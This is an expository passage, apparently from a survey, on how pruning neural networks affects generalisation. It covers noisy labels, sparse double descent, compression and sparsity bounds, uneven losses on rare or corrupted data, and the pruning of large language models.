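Jin and colleagues say that pruning reduces the harm from noisy labels, while He and colleagues say that it can aggravate overfitting. The two findings are compatible, because reporting only the best sparsity leaves out any drop in test accuracy at other sparsities. A claim that pruning helps or hurts on noisy data should therefore include the sparsity.

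The best sparsity can also jump suddenly as noise increases, as Quétu and Tartaglione found for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Label noise (%) | Best test accuracy (%) | Sparsity (%) | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.66 | 86.58 | Light |
| 12.5 | 87.57 | 86.58 | Light |
| 15 | 86.98 | 99.81 | Sweet |
| 20 | 85.72 | 99.81 | Sweet |
| 50 | 77.12 | 99.88 | Sweet |

The best network had been through nine rounds of pruning at 12.5% noise and 28 rounds at 15%. Test accuracy peaks twice as sparsity increases, and the peak at high sparsity overtakes the other as wrong labels become more common. Researchers who reported only the best network would recommend moderate pruning at 10% noise and removing nearly everything at 20%, and their results would not show the poor networks between the two peaks.

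### Avoiding the dip

Later researchers treated the dip mainly as a practical problem, because it misleads engineers who stop pruning when accuracy first falls. Quétu and colleagues tried stronger weight decay on a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With the usual weight decay of 0.03, the dip appeared at every noise level. Raising it to 1 removed the dip at 10% and 20% noise, and raising it to 3 removed the dip at 50%. But the strongly regularised transformers tolerated much less pruning.

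In *The Quest of Finding the Antidote to Sparse Double Descent*, Quétu and Milovanović (2023) found that the transformer with the best weight decay reached 71.5% accuracy at 87% sparsity on CIFAR-10 with 10% label noise. With ordinary weight decay, pruning past the dip in accuracy gave 74.5% at 99% sparsity. Weight decay also removed the dip for LeNet-300-100 on MNIST, but not for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Quétu and Tartaglione found that dropout and stronger data augmentation did not remove the dip for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with 50% label noise either.

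Their own remedy was to combine distillation from a teacher network with training on the given labels. At 20% noise, the VGG-like network reached 74.5% with pruning alone, 81.5% with a dense ResNet-18 as its teacher, and 86.9% with a pruned one. The dip disappeared with both teachers. The teacher's outputs are probably better training targets than the noisy labels, so at least part of the gain comes from them rather than from sparsity.

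*SAFE* tests a remedy that combines pruning with a training rule that favours flat solutions. The rule computes each update at nearby weights where the loss is higher. The table compares this method with a similar pruning method that lacks the rule, using ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

| Sparsity (%) | Ordinary, 25% noise (%) | Flatness-seeking, 25% noise (%) | Ordinary, 50% noise (%) | Flatness-seeking, 50% noise (%) |
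|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 77.00 | 90.58 | 59.18 | 86.51 |
| 80 | 76.18 | 91.25 | 62.67 | 86.55 |
| 90 | 79.40 | 90.68 | 66.64 | 86.49 |
| 95 | 77.71 | 89.86 | 67.10 | 85.18 |

With ordinary pruning at 25% label noise, validation accuracy dipped slightly at 80% sparsity and recovered at 90%. With the flatness-seeking rule, accuracy did not dip and was 11 to 15 points higher. Seeking flat solutions can therefore be a more effective defence than removing weights, even if He et al. are right that flatness does not explain why sparse networks resist wrong labels.

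At 50% label noise, the accuracy of networks pruned in the ordinary way rose by about eight points as sparsity increased from 70% to 95%. The accuracy of the flatness-seeking networks did not improve, and it fell by about a point near 95%. Removing more weights helped only the networks that had no better protection against memorising wrong labels. But the comparison stops at 95% sparsity, and the best sparsities Quétu and Tartaglione found for a larger network were above 99%.

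## Proofs about pruned and sparsely connected networks

In experiments, pruning usually comes with extra training, so the effect of sparsity is hard to separate out. Theorems can isolate that effect, and several prove better guarantees for sparser networks. But most of these guarantees are only upper bounds on error, and a network with a smaller upper bound can still make more mistakes.

### How a generalisation bound works

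A generalisation bound is a guaranteed ceiling on a trained network's error on new data, or on its gap. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, define it as a limit that holds with high probability over the random draw of the training set. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$
\text{true error}\le\text{training error}+\epsilon(n,\delta),
$$

where the allowance *ε* depends on the number of training examples *n* and on some measure of complexity. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it guarantees nothing useful, such as an error of at most 100%.

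One of the simplest bounds counts bits. For a network fixed before anyone sees the data, the chance that its error on *n* random examples is more than *ε* below its true error is at most e^(−2*nε*²). Training uses the data to choose a network, so the guarantee has to cover every network that training could have produced. To do this, give each possible network a binary description in advance, and allow a network with *b* bits a share δ/2ᵇ of the total risk δ. As long as no description is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2*nε*²) equal to δ/2ᵇ gives

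$$
\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .
$$

Han and colleagues trained LeNet-300-100 on 60,000 digits. If one bit per weight is enough, the dense network needs 267,000 bits, and the upper bound on its gap is 124 percentage points, which is vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 100. The pruned network needs 22,000 bits for its weights and about 110,000 more to record which weights remain, so its bound is 87 points. Pruning lowers the bound by 37 points, but it lowered the measured test error by only 0.05 points.

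The upper bound on the gap between training and test accuracy, like the gap itself, is close to zero for a network with every weight removed, even though that network is useless. A proof that pruning reduces test error would need an upper bound on the pruned network's test error that is below a lower bound on the dense network's.

### Compressible networks

Theorists have used the fact that large networks can lose most of their weights to explain why those networks generalise at all. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, start from a trained network *f* and a simpler network *g* with *q* adjustable numbers, each of which can take *r* values. If the outputs of *g* stay within γ of those of *f* on every training example, then with high probability

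$$
\text{error}(g)\le\text{margin error}_\gamma(f)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{q\log r}{n}}\right).
$$

The margin error counts a training example as wrong unless the correct class wins by more than γ.

Their method compresses each layer with random projections rather than pruning. It works because a disturbance in one layer of a trained network fades as it passes through later layers. In a VGG-19 with 92.45% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10, the method needed about 23,000 numbers for a layer of 2.36 million weights. For one early layer, however, it needed nearly six times as many numbers as the layer had weights. These counts leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they do not give a usable guarantee.

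In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) calculated ceilings on the error of networks they had pruned. They removed 98.5% of the weights of LeNet-5, rounded the rest to a few shared values, and obtained a ceiling of 46% for reading digits. For a MobileNet with 67% of its weights removed, the ceiling on ImageNet was 96.5%, while the pruned network's validation error was about 40%. Both ceilings apply to versions of the networks with a little random noise added to the remaining weights. Guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give an error of 99.9%, so even the MobileNet ceiling is not vacuous, but it is far too loose to rank two networks whose accuracy differs by a percentage point.

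Zhou and colleagues also proved that a training procedure that overfits heavily cannot, on average, produce networks with short descriptions, because the networks have to store information about their training examples. To test this, they trained a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with varying shares of random labels. Removing half the weights left training accuracy essentially unchanged in every network, even when all the labels were random. The networks with more random labels deteriorated faster only at higher sparsities. Being able to remove half of a network's weights without reducing its training accuracy is therefore not evidence that it has learned anything general.

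Arora and colleagues note that their guarantee covers the compressed network, not the original. *Compression based bound for non-compressed network* (2019) and *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) later extended such guarantees to the original network. *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives a bound on the dense network's gap that is smaller when more weights can be removed at random without raising the training loss.

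Bazinet and colleagues use an upper bound on a simple network's error rate to derive one for a complex network, by measuring how often the two disagree on unlabelled examples. If the two networks classify 3% of new images differently, their error rates differ by at most three percentage points. A bound of 10% for a pruned network then gives a bound of 13% for its dense original, plus an allowance for estimating the disagreement from a sample. This method always gives the dense network a higher bound, even if it makes fewer mistakes.

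*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures complexity without removing any weights. It divides the training set into blocks, trains a network on the first few, records the loss on the next, and repeats until it has used every block. The measure is the total of these losses minus the final network's loss on the whole training set. Its correlation with generalisation error was above 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But the paper's theorem concerns networks that fit the training data nearly perfectly, for which the subtracted loss is close to zero. The measure is then almost entirely loss on examples the network had not yet trained on, so one would expect it to be closely related to test error.

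### Random pruning before training

Bounds based on compression describe a network after training. *Pruning Before Training May Improve Generalization, Provably* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) instead analyses gradient descent to find out how sparsity changes what a network learns. Each input in its data model consists of two blocks of *d* numbers, and the order of the blocks is random. One block is the signal, with a single nonzero number whose position gives the class, and the other is random noise.

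The network has *m* units for each of *K* classes. Its score for class *j* is

$$
F_j(x)=\sum_{r=1}^{m}\Big[\sigma\big(\langle w_{j,r}\odot M_{j,r},x_1\rangle\big)+\sigma\big(\langle w_{j,r}\odot M_{j,r},x_2\rangle\big)\Big],\qquad \sigma(z)=\max(0,z)^3,
$$

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two blocks, *w* holds a unit's weights and *M* is its mask. The mask keeps each weight with probability *p*, independently of the data, and stays fixed throughout training. Since *p* is the share kept, *p* = 0.3 means a sparsity of 70%. The theorems also require small random starting weights, a signal stronger than the noise, and far more input dimensions than training examples.

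The first theorem covers mild pruning, where *p* is at least a constant times log *d*/*m*. With probability close to one, gradient descent brings the training loss below a small target *ε*, and

$$
\text{test loss}\le O(K\epsilon)+\exp(-n^2/p).
$$

The second term shrinks as *p* falls, so more pruning lowers the upper bound, but only by a minute amount. With 100 training examples, this term is e^(−10,000) for the dense network and e^(−20,000) with half the weights removed. The first term does not depend on *p* and is much larger under the theorem's conditions. Yang and colleagues also do not prove a lower bound on the dense network's loss. The theorem also covers dense networks (*p* = 1), so they generalise well too.

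Pruning helps because it reduces the noise while barely weakening the signal. The signal for a class occupies one coordinate, and a unit can detect it only if the weight for that coordinate survives pruning. With 100 units per class and *p* = 0.3, about 30 units keep that weight. Because the network cubes its units' outputs, the unit that starts out best aligned with the signal grows fastest and soon dominates, so losing the other 70 hardly matters. The noise is spread over all *d* coordinates, and each unit receives only 30% of them, which cuts the variance of the noise in its output to 30% of its value in the dense network.

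This depends on the signal being concentrated in some coordinates. Yang and colleagues point out that if it were spread evenly over all of them, pruning would weaken signal and noise equally. They suggest that their model is closer to the later layers of a deep network, where only some units respond to each class, than to raw images.

### A perfect fit without the signal

The second theorem concerns much heavier pruning, with *p* proportional to 1/(*Km* log *d*). The training loss still falls below the target, but the test loss is at least of order log *K*, the loss from guessing. On average, fewer than one of the *Km* connections between a unit and its own class's signal survives, so there is a good chance that none do. Each training example still has its own random noise vector, and in high dimensions these vectors are almost at right angles to one another. The remaining weights can therefore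 fit every training example using its noise, which does not help on new examples.

This is the reverse of what the size-reduction hypothesis predicts. The network with the fewest weights is the one that memorises, even though every label is correct. Training accuracy does not reveal the problem, because mildly pruned and over-pruned networks both fit the training data perfectly. The theorem covers less extreme pruning than the experiments described earlier, in which training accuracy collapsed along with test accuracy. Yang and colleagues add that with still fewer weights, gradient descent can no longer memorise the noise efficiently.

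Simulations to check the theory used artificial data with two classes, 100 training examples and a network 150 units wide. With moderate noise, networks with up to half their weights removed did about as well as the dense one, and those with 30% removed did noticeably better. Beyond 50%, test error rose sharply while training accuracy stayed perfect. With twice the noise, the dense network did badly and mild pruning helped. These simulations are better evidence for a benefit than the theorem is, because they compare the networks' actual errors instead of upper bounds on those errors.

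Results on real images were more modest. A fully connected network on MNIST performed as well as its dense original up to about 79% sparsity, and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 did so up to about 36%. The theory does not establish what happens between mild pruning and over-pruning.

### Where the remaining connections are

Pham, Ta and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Pruning at Initialisation through the lens of Graphon Limit*, studied several ways of choosing a mask before training, the simplest of which is to choose it at random. They proved that in a network with one hidden layer, the pattern of surviving connections approaches a fixed function, called a graphon, as the numbers of inputs and hidden units grow without limit. The graphon gives the probability that a connection between a given input and a given hidden unit survives.

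For random pruning and for magnitude pruning of the starting weights, this probability is the same everywhere. SNIP, a method that uses gradients, scores the connection from input *i* to unit *j* as

$$
S_{ij}\propto |x_i|\cdot|a_j\,\sigma'(h_j)|\cdot|\theta_{ij}|,
$$

which multiplies the size of the input, the sensitivity of the output to the unit, and the size of the weight. It keeps more connections to large inputs and influential units.

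Pham and colleagues then derived an upper bound on error for infinitely wide networks whose weights barely move from their starting values. They calculated the bound's complexity term for networks with 4,096 units on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. With 20% or 40% of connections left, the term was much lower for SNIP than for random pruning. With 70% or more left, the two were similar. They take this to explain why SNIP outperforms random pruning at high sparsity, but in this experiment they compared only one term of the bound, not test errors.

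The benefit Yang and colleagues find from pruning appears only because training moves the weights far enough for the best-placed units to dominate. They calculate that near the starting weights, random pruning multiplies the average signal by *p* but the noise by only √*p*. Keeping a quarter of the weights would leave 25% of the signal and 50% of the noise, so any amount of pruning would seem harmful there.

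*Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (Liang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that are sparse by design. Each unit in its two-layer network receives only small patches of the input, as in an image classifier's first layer. The paper considers solutions at which gradient descent is stable. With learning rate η, a step multiplies the distance to a minimum of curvature *h* by 1 − η*h*, so gradient descent moves away from minima whose curvature exceeds 2/η.

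This limit on curvature constrains a unit's weights, but only weakly if the unit responds to few patches. For inputs spread uniformly over a high-dimensional sphere and networks with bounded outputs, Liang and colleagues prove that the upper bound on the gap shrinks roughly as *n*^(−1/6) when patches are small, so halving the bound takes about 64 times as many examples. Fully connected networks have no useful guarantee of this kind in the same setting.

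Their other theorem shows how the protection can fail. If every example with a nonzero label contains a patch of maximum length that occurs nowhere else in the training set, some network fits all the labels perfectly and still satisfies the curvature limit. This network needs only one unit per example, and each unit responds to a single patch.

Which case applies depends on both the number of connections and where they go. Suppose an input has nine numbers, of which only the first, fourth and seventh are nonzero, and each patch covers three. A patch of three consecutive numbers contains one nonzero number and two zeros. If a patch instead takes every third number, it can contain all three nonzero ones, which makes single examples much easier to isolate.

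Natural images seem to be a favourable case. Three directions account for 90% of the variation in 3-by-3 colour patches from CIFAR-10, which contain 27 numbers each, while whole images need more than 100. When Liang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, the patch-based network mostly did not fit the noise, while a fully connected network of the same width did. Pruning individual weights from a fully connected layer would not normally produce such patches. A unit that lost 90% of its 3,072 inputs at random would still have about 307, scattered over the image.

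In *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, Nong and Ledent (2026) bound the gap using the number of nonzero weights. For a fully connected network with *L* layers and *s* nonzero weights, the bound grows as √(*Ls*/*n*), apart from smaller terms and logarithmic factors. They measure the gap with a loss that also penalises correct answers given by a narrow margin. The theorem requires bounded inputs and standard activation functions, but it applies however the zeros arose, including by pruning after training.

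By this formula, removing 90% of the weights divides the main term by about 3.2. Even without constants and logarithms, that term would be about 3.7 for LeNet-300-100 before pruning and 1.05 after, both above the largest possible gap of 1. Nong and Ledent acknowledge that their bounds remain vacuous for large, deep networks. A more general version of the theorem also tightens the bound when weights are merely close to zero, so a dense network with many tiny weights can have a good bound before pruning.

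The pruning literature, including work by Bartoldson and colleagues, has been cited as evidence that sparse networks generalise better. In Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments, however, the benefit remained after the removed filters were restored.

### From the theorems to pruning after training

The theorems about random masks do not apply to magnitude pruning after training, which is the usual practice. In Yang and colleagues' model, training produces large weights on the signal, so magnitude pruning afterwards would probably keep them and avoid the failure in the second theorem. For the same reason, Pham and colleagues' result that magnitude pruning leaves connections evenly spread holds for random starting weights, not trained ones.

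*Generalization Bounds for Magnitude-Based Pruning via Sparse Matrix Sketching* (2023) comes closer to how networks are usually pruned. Its upper bounds on generalisation error were orders of magnitude lower than standard bounds based on the size of the weights. From MNIST to CIFAR-10, its bound and the true generalisation error both rose about tenfold, while the other bounds rose at least ten-million-fold. Its bound is therefore a better guide to which dataset is harder, but these results do not establish that pruning lowered the error on either dataset.

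Other proofs about trained networks address how closely the pruned network reproduces the dense one. *Theoretical Guarantees for One-Shot Magnitude Pruning and Compute-Adaptive Early Exit* (2026) describes several, including one for Net-Trim, which prunes each layer while keeping its outputs consistent. Such a guarantee limits both the damage and the improvement that pruning can cause, since a network whose outputs closely match another's makes mostly the same mistakes.

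Yang and colleagues assume that every label is correct, so the two-layer pruning theorems also don't cover wrong labels, the case in which Jin and colleagues found the largest benefit from having fewer weights.

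## Pruned networks on shifted data and rare examples

Most comparisons between pruned and dense networks have used average accuracy on test examples from the same source as the training examples. Two networks with the same average accuracy can make different mistakes. Heavily pruned networks often lose the most accuracy on rare classes and corrupted images, although some pruning methods seem to avoid this.

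### How an average can hide losses

Overall accuracy is an average over groups of examples, weighted by their size. If group *g* makes up a share π_*g* of the test set, then

$$
\text{change in overall accuracy}=\sum_g \pi_g\times(\text{change in accuracy on group } g).
$$

A small gain on a large group can therefore cancel a large loss on a small one. In the following invented figures, 900 of 1,000 test images belong to a common group and 100 to a rare one.

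| Network | Training accuracy (%) | Common group (%) | Rare group (%) | Overall test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100 | 95 | 75 | 93 | 7 |
| Pruned | 100 | 97 | 57 | 93 | 7 |

The pruned network classifies 18 more common images correctly than the dense network, but 18 fewer rare ones. Its overall accuracy and its gap between training and test accuracy are therefore unchanged, while its error rate on rare images is 43% instead of 25%. If rare images later make up half of the data, the dense network will score 85% and the pruned one 77%. Pruning that reduces accuracy on rare examples can therefore also reduce accuracy on shifted data, meaning data from a different source or mixture than the training set.

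*Balancing Act* (2023) measures the harm of pruning by the change in each group's accuracy, and treats the harm as evenly spread when all groups change by similar amounts. The harm is uneven in its example, where one group gains 2 points and the other loses 18.

### Images on which pruned and dense networks disagree

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for such losses in real networks. They trained 30 dense networks and, at each sparsity, 30 pruned ones, whose smallest weights they removed gradually during training. The pruned networks got no extra retraining, so longer training cannot explain the differences.

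For each class, they subtracted a network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class, and tested at the 5% significance level whether the result differed between the dense and pruned groups. They also found the label that each group of 30 networks predicted most often for each test image, and called the image a Pruning Identified Exemplar if these labels differed between the two groups. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 50,000 test images.

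| Treatment | Accuracy (%) | Classes significantly affected | Images with a different favourite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 76.68 | | |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| Weights rounded to 16 bits | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |

Among the affected classes, the average loss in accuracy was far larger than the average gain, so a small number of classes accounted for much of the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, pruning significantly affected at most two of the ten classes.

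The evidence that pruning affects classes unevenly is weakest at low sparsity, where the pruned network performs most like the dense one. With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance level, about 50 would pass the test by chance, only slightly fewer than the 68 that passed at 30% sparsity. At 90% sparsity, 637 classes passed, far more than chance would explain, but overall accuracy had also fallen by four points, which engineers would notice without testing individual classes.

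The count of images needs similar caution. Rounding the weights to 16 bits barely changed accuracy, yet it changed the most common predicted label for more images than removing 30% of the weights did. The networks were probably split almost evenly on many of these images, so a second group of dense networks might have disagreed with the first on some of them.

The disputed images were also unusually hard. A dense network correctly classified only 39.8% of those identified at 90% sparsity, compared with 81.2% of the other images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine 1,230 images without telling them which were disputed. These people found several objects in 59% of the disputed images and 40% of the rest. They found that 44% of the disputed images required a choice between very similar classes, compared with 9% of the rest. They also judged the official label wrong or inadequate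 for 20% of the disputed images and 9% of the rest, so some of the measured losses may be disagreements with a bad label.

Whether pruning appears to affect groups unevenly can depend on how the errors are divided. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) tested networks that judge whether a celebrity in a photograph is blond. Removing 95% of the weights raised the error rate by about a quarter of its original value for both men and women. But the survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that the rate at which the network wrongly called men blond rose by 49.5% of its original value, compared with 6.3% for everyone else. The same pruning raised the total error rate by 21% for younger people and 36% for older people.

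### Pruning or small size

The uneven effects might come from a network's small size rather than from pruning, in which case narrower dense networks would show them too. Hooker and colleagues' results can't settle this because they compared pruned networks only with full-size ones. Jin and colleagues found that narrowing a network and pruning it heavily both raise training loss on almost every group of examples. This is consistent with size being the cause, but training loss doesn't show how test accuracy varies by class.

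Ordinary training can make a dense network favour easy examples even before pruning, so the dense original is not a neutral standard. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, show that the difference in accuracy between an easy and a hard group can be larger when one network is trained on both than when a separate network is trained on each.

Good, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, studied datasets with equally common classes, so that rarity could not be the cause. They measured how far each class stood from the average as

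$$
\frac{\text{accuracy on the class}-\text{overall accuracy}}{\text{overall accuracy}}.
$$

If pruning lowers accuracy from 90% to 70% on one class and from 70% to 50% on another, the classes remain 20 points apart. But this measure rises from 12.5% to 16.7% for the better class and falls from −12.5% to −16.7% for the worse, so an equal loss in points appears as a wider gap.

Good and colleagues trained 30 networks for each combination of architecture and dataset. Heavy magnitude pruning widened the differences between classes, and more so in smaller networks, which is consistent with too few weights remaining. However, removing weights at random from a ResNet-56 did not widen the differences at any sparsity, so the number of weights cannot be the whole cause.

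After light pruning, the differences in accuracy between classes narrowed and overall accuracy rose. Pruning may not be the cause, because the researchers trained the pruned networks further after removing the weights and compared them with dense networks that had not had this extra training, which could have helped the weaker classes.

Other researchers have studied why pruning reduces accuracy more for some classes than for others. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) reports that, at a given sparsity, classes with fewer training examples or more complex images lose the most accuracy. In *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022) link unequal losses to differences between groups in gradient size and distance from the decision boundary, where the network switches from one answer to another. A small change in the network can change its answer for an example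 close to that boundary.

Pruning does not always reduce accuracy on rare or difficult groups. *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* (2024) measured each language model's accuracy on the group where it performed worst. As sparsity rose, this accuracy generally fell for sentence comparison and for US Supreme Court opinions, but rose for online comments.

### How many weights a network can lose when the images change

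Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, asked how much pruning a network tolerates on different kinds of data. They defined its prune potential on a data source *D* as the highest sparsity at which its error stays within half a percentage point of the dense network's:

$$
P(D)=\max\{s:\ \text{error}_D(\text{pruned to sparsity }s)-\text{error}_D(\text{dense})\le 0.5\}.
$$

They trained networks on ordinary images and tested them on images with added noise, blur, fog, snow, altered contrast and other corruptions, mostly at the third of five severity levels. They also used two collections of new photographs, CIFAR-10.1 and ObjectNet, and a task in which a network labels every pixel in an image. The table gives the average prune potential for magnitude pruning of single weights and of whole filters. The first three networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and the last on ImageNet.

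| Network | Weights, ordinary images (%) | Weights, corrupted images (%) | Filters, ordinary images (%) | Filters, corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 84.9 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 55.3 |
| VGG16 | 98.0 | 80.9 | 85.4 | 66.3 |
| WRN16-8 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 86.2 | 75.7 |
| ResNet18 | 85.8 | 63.6 | 13.7 | 13.5 |

VGG16 needed only 2% of its weights to match the dense network on ordinary test images, but about 19% on corrupted ones. At 2%, its error rate on ordinary images was about one percentage point lower than the dense network's. WRN16-8, a wide network, could be pruned as heavily as VGG16 on ordinary images and nearly as heavily on corrupted ones, so accuracy on ordinary images did not show which of the two heavily pruned networks would do worse on corrupted ones.

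For several kinds of noise, ResNet20's prune potential fell almost to zero, although people could still recognise the noisy pictures easily. A prune potential of zero means that even the lightest pruning raised error by more than half a percentage point, but the loss can still be modest. Averaged over the corruptions, pruning single weights raised error by up to about two percentage points more than it did on ordinary images, and pruning filters by up to about three.

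Hooker and colleagues found larger losses at 90% sparsity. Pruning lowered accuracy from 42.2% to 25.3% on ImageNet pictures with impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels. On brightened pictures, it lowered accuracy from 69.5% to 64.1%, a 5.4-point loss that was only slightly larger than the four-point loss on ordinary pictures.

Liebenwein and colleagues repeated the full training schedule after each round of pruning, but do not report results for a dense network trained for the same total time. Sparsity and training time rose together, so either could have made the networks more fragile. Hooker and colleagues' networks were also fragile without these extra rounds of training, so removing weights is the more likely cause.

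Training on corrupted images can reduce the problem. When Liebenwein and colleagues added nine of the corruptions to the training images, they could again remove about 85% of ResNet20's weights, although its prune potential stayed much lower for some corruptions it had not trained on. All the test corruptions belonged to the same four broad families as the training ones, so this training may not help with unforeseen kinds of change. The researchers advise against pruning at all if such changes are likely.

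### Pruned networks that do better on corrupted images

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, argue that particular pruning methods cause the loss of accuracy on corrupted images. They used six methods to prune five networks to sparsities between 50% and 95%, and tested them on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Pruning once and then fine-tuning lowered accuracy on these images, as did gradual pruning, the method Hooker and colleagues used.

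Two methods that repeat the training schedule after each round of pruning gave consistent, moderate gains on both ordinary and corrupted images. One resets the surviving weights to their early values, as in later lottery ticket experiments, and the other resets only the learning rate. Two other methods, which search a random network for connections to keep and never train the weights, gave larger gains on corrupted images, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on ordinary ones.

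Liebenwein and colleagues used essentially the method that resets only the learning rate, yet found that it made networks more fragile. Part of the conflict between their results and those of Diffenderfer and colleagues may come from how each group measured robustness. Liebenwein and colleagues looked for the sparsity at which a network first falls behind its dense original on each corruption, while Diffenderfer and colleagues averaged accuracy over all 15 corruptions, so gains on some could offset losses on others. Diffenderfer and colleagues also suggest that the networks in earlier studies may have been too small to prune safely.

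The successful methods that train weights also give the pruned network many times the usual amount of training. Diffenderfer and colleagues describe no such extended schedule for their dense baselines. Extra training explained most of the gains from pruning on clean data, and it could explain these gains too.

### Domain-aware pruning and its baselines

*Domain-Aware Pruning* trained a ResNet-50 on images from several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, then froze the weights and learned a mask over them. It tested the masked network on a domain left out of training, and repeated this for every domain in five benchmarks.

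With 20% or 40% of its weights removed, the network averaged 65.9%, higher than nine of eleven dense methods, equal to another, and a point below the best. But the researchers trained only the plainest dense baseline themselves, which was the network they pruned, and took the other dense results from earlier publications. That baseline already averaged 65.7%, higher than eight of the other ten methods. Pruning added 0.2 points, so most of the lead over those eight methods existed before pruning.

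| Benchmark | Dense original (%) | 20% removed (%) | 40% removed (%) | Sparsity chosen on training domains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7 | 85.8 | 87.8 | 87.0 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 77.2 | 76.8 | 73.6 |
| OfficeHome | 67.7 | 69.0 | 69.9 | 64.2 |
| TerraIncognita | 54.2 | 53.2 | 51.1 | 47.1 |
| DomainNet | 43.6 | 44.5 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

At 40% sparsity, accuracy rises by about two points on PACS and OfficeHome, which offsets a three-point drop on TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife photographs. The paper describes the network with 20% sparsity as the best of all on TerraIncognita, but in its table the dense original scores a point higher. The paper also reports the dense network's accuracy on PACS as 85.7% in one table and 84.4% in another, a difference larger than the average gain.

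Engineers have no images from an unseen domain, so they can't choose the sparsity by measuring accuracy there. The last column gives the results for sparsities chosen using held-out images from the training domains instead. These sparsities were much higher, averaging between 63% and 79%, and the pruned networks did worse than the dense ones on three of the five benchmarks.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of removing weights, because the dense network received no training comparable to learning the mask. The mask was learned over a run of 100,000 steps, and the lightly pruned networks came from early points in that run. Removing the smallest 40% of the weights without learning a mask gave 67.0% accuracy on OfficeHome, below the dense network's 67.7%, so having fewer weights was not enough to improve accuracy.

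The researchers attribute the gains to removing weights that serve only particular domains. Their method scores each weight by whether training on the different domains would change it in the same direction. But switching off this score made almost no difference at low sparsity, where the average gain appeared. The benefit there seems to come from learning a mask on the training images. Researchers could test whether this requires removing any weights by learning a nonzero scaling factor for each weight in the dense network over the same number of steps.

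## Pruning large language models

The image classifiers in these experiments usually trained on the same pictures dozens or hundreds of times. Large language models have usually had so much text available that they train on most passages only once or a few times, which gives them much less opportunity to overfit. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) describes a single pass through the data as the usual assumption in pretraining, the initial training on a large text collection, but adds that developers increasingly have to repeat text because good text is limited.

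A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both. In this section, the gap is held-out loss minus training loss.

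### Training on each passage once

A language model on its first pass through the training data learns from examples it has not seen before, as did the image classifiers that Nakkiran and colleagues trained on fresh examples. *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (2024) concludes that the model's training loss is then in effect a test loss, so there should be almost no gap between training and test performance. This no longer holds once the model starts a second pass over the same data.

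This is an argument rather than a measurement, but experiments are consistent with it. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that dropout worsened loss and scores on grammar and question answering when models made one pass over the training data. If those models had been overfitting badly, dropout should have helped. Repeating the data a few times also seems to do little harm. In *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), validation loss fell throughout training when models saw the text four times, while some models clearly overfitted when they saw it 128 times.

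The argument applies only to the loss recorded on each passage during training, before the model has learned from it. A finished model may still have a lower loss on its training text than on new text, and it may have memorised particular passages.

### Perplexity and accuracy after pruning

If a model has barely overfitted, removing weights should not improve its predictions on new text. *AutoAssumption* (2026) compares 12 ways of pruning LLaMA-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. For five of them, the table gives the pruned model's perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The dense model's perplexity was 5.68.

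| Sparsity (%) | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda | Pruner-Zero | Pruner-Zero LG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.81 | 5.70 | 5.70 | 5.68 | 5.68 |
| 20 | 6.02 | 5.80 | 5.82 | 5.73 | 5.72 |
| 30 | 6.67 | 5.97 | 6.00 | 5.85 | 5.82 |
| 40 | 8.59 | 6.32 | 6.39 | 6.18 | 6.08 |

None of the 12 methods beat the dense model at any of these sparsities, and only the two versions of Pruner-Zero matched it, at 10% sparsity. With half the weights removed, those two methods lowered average accuracy on seven tasks from 60.4% to about 55%.

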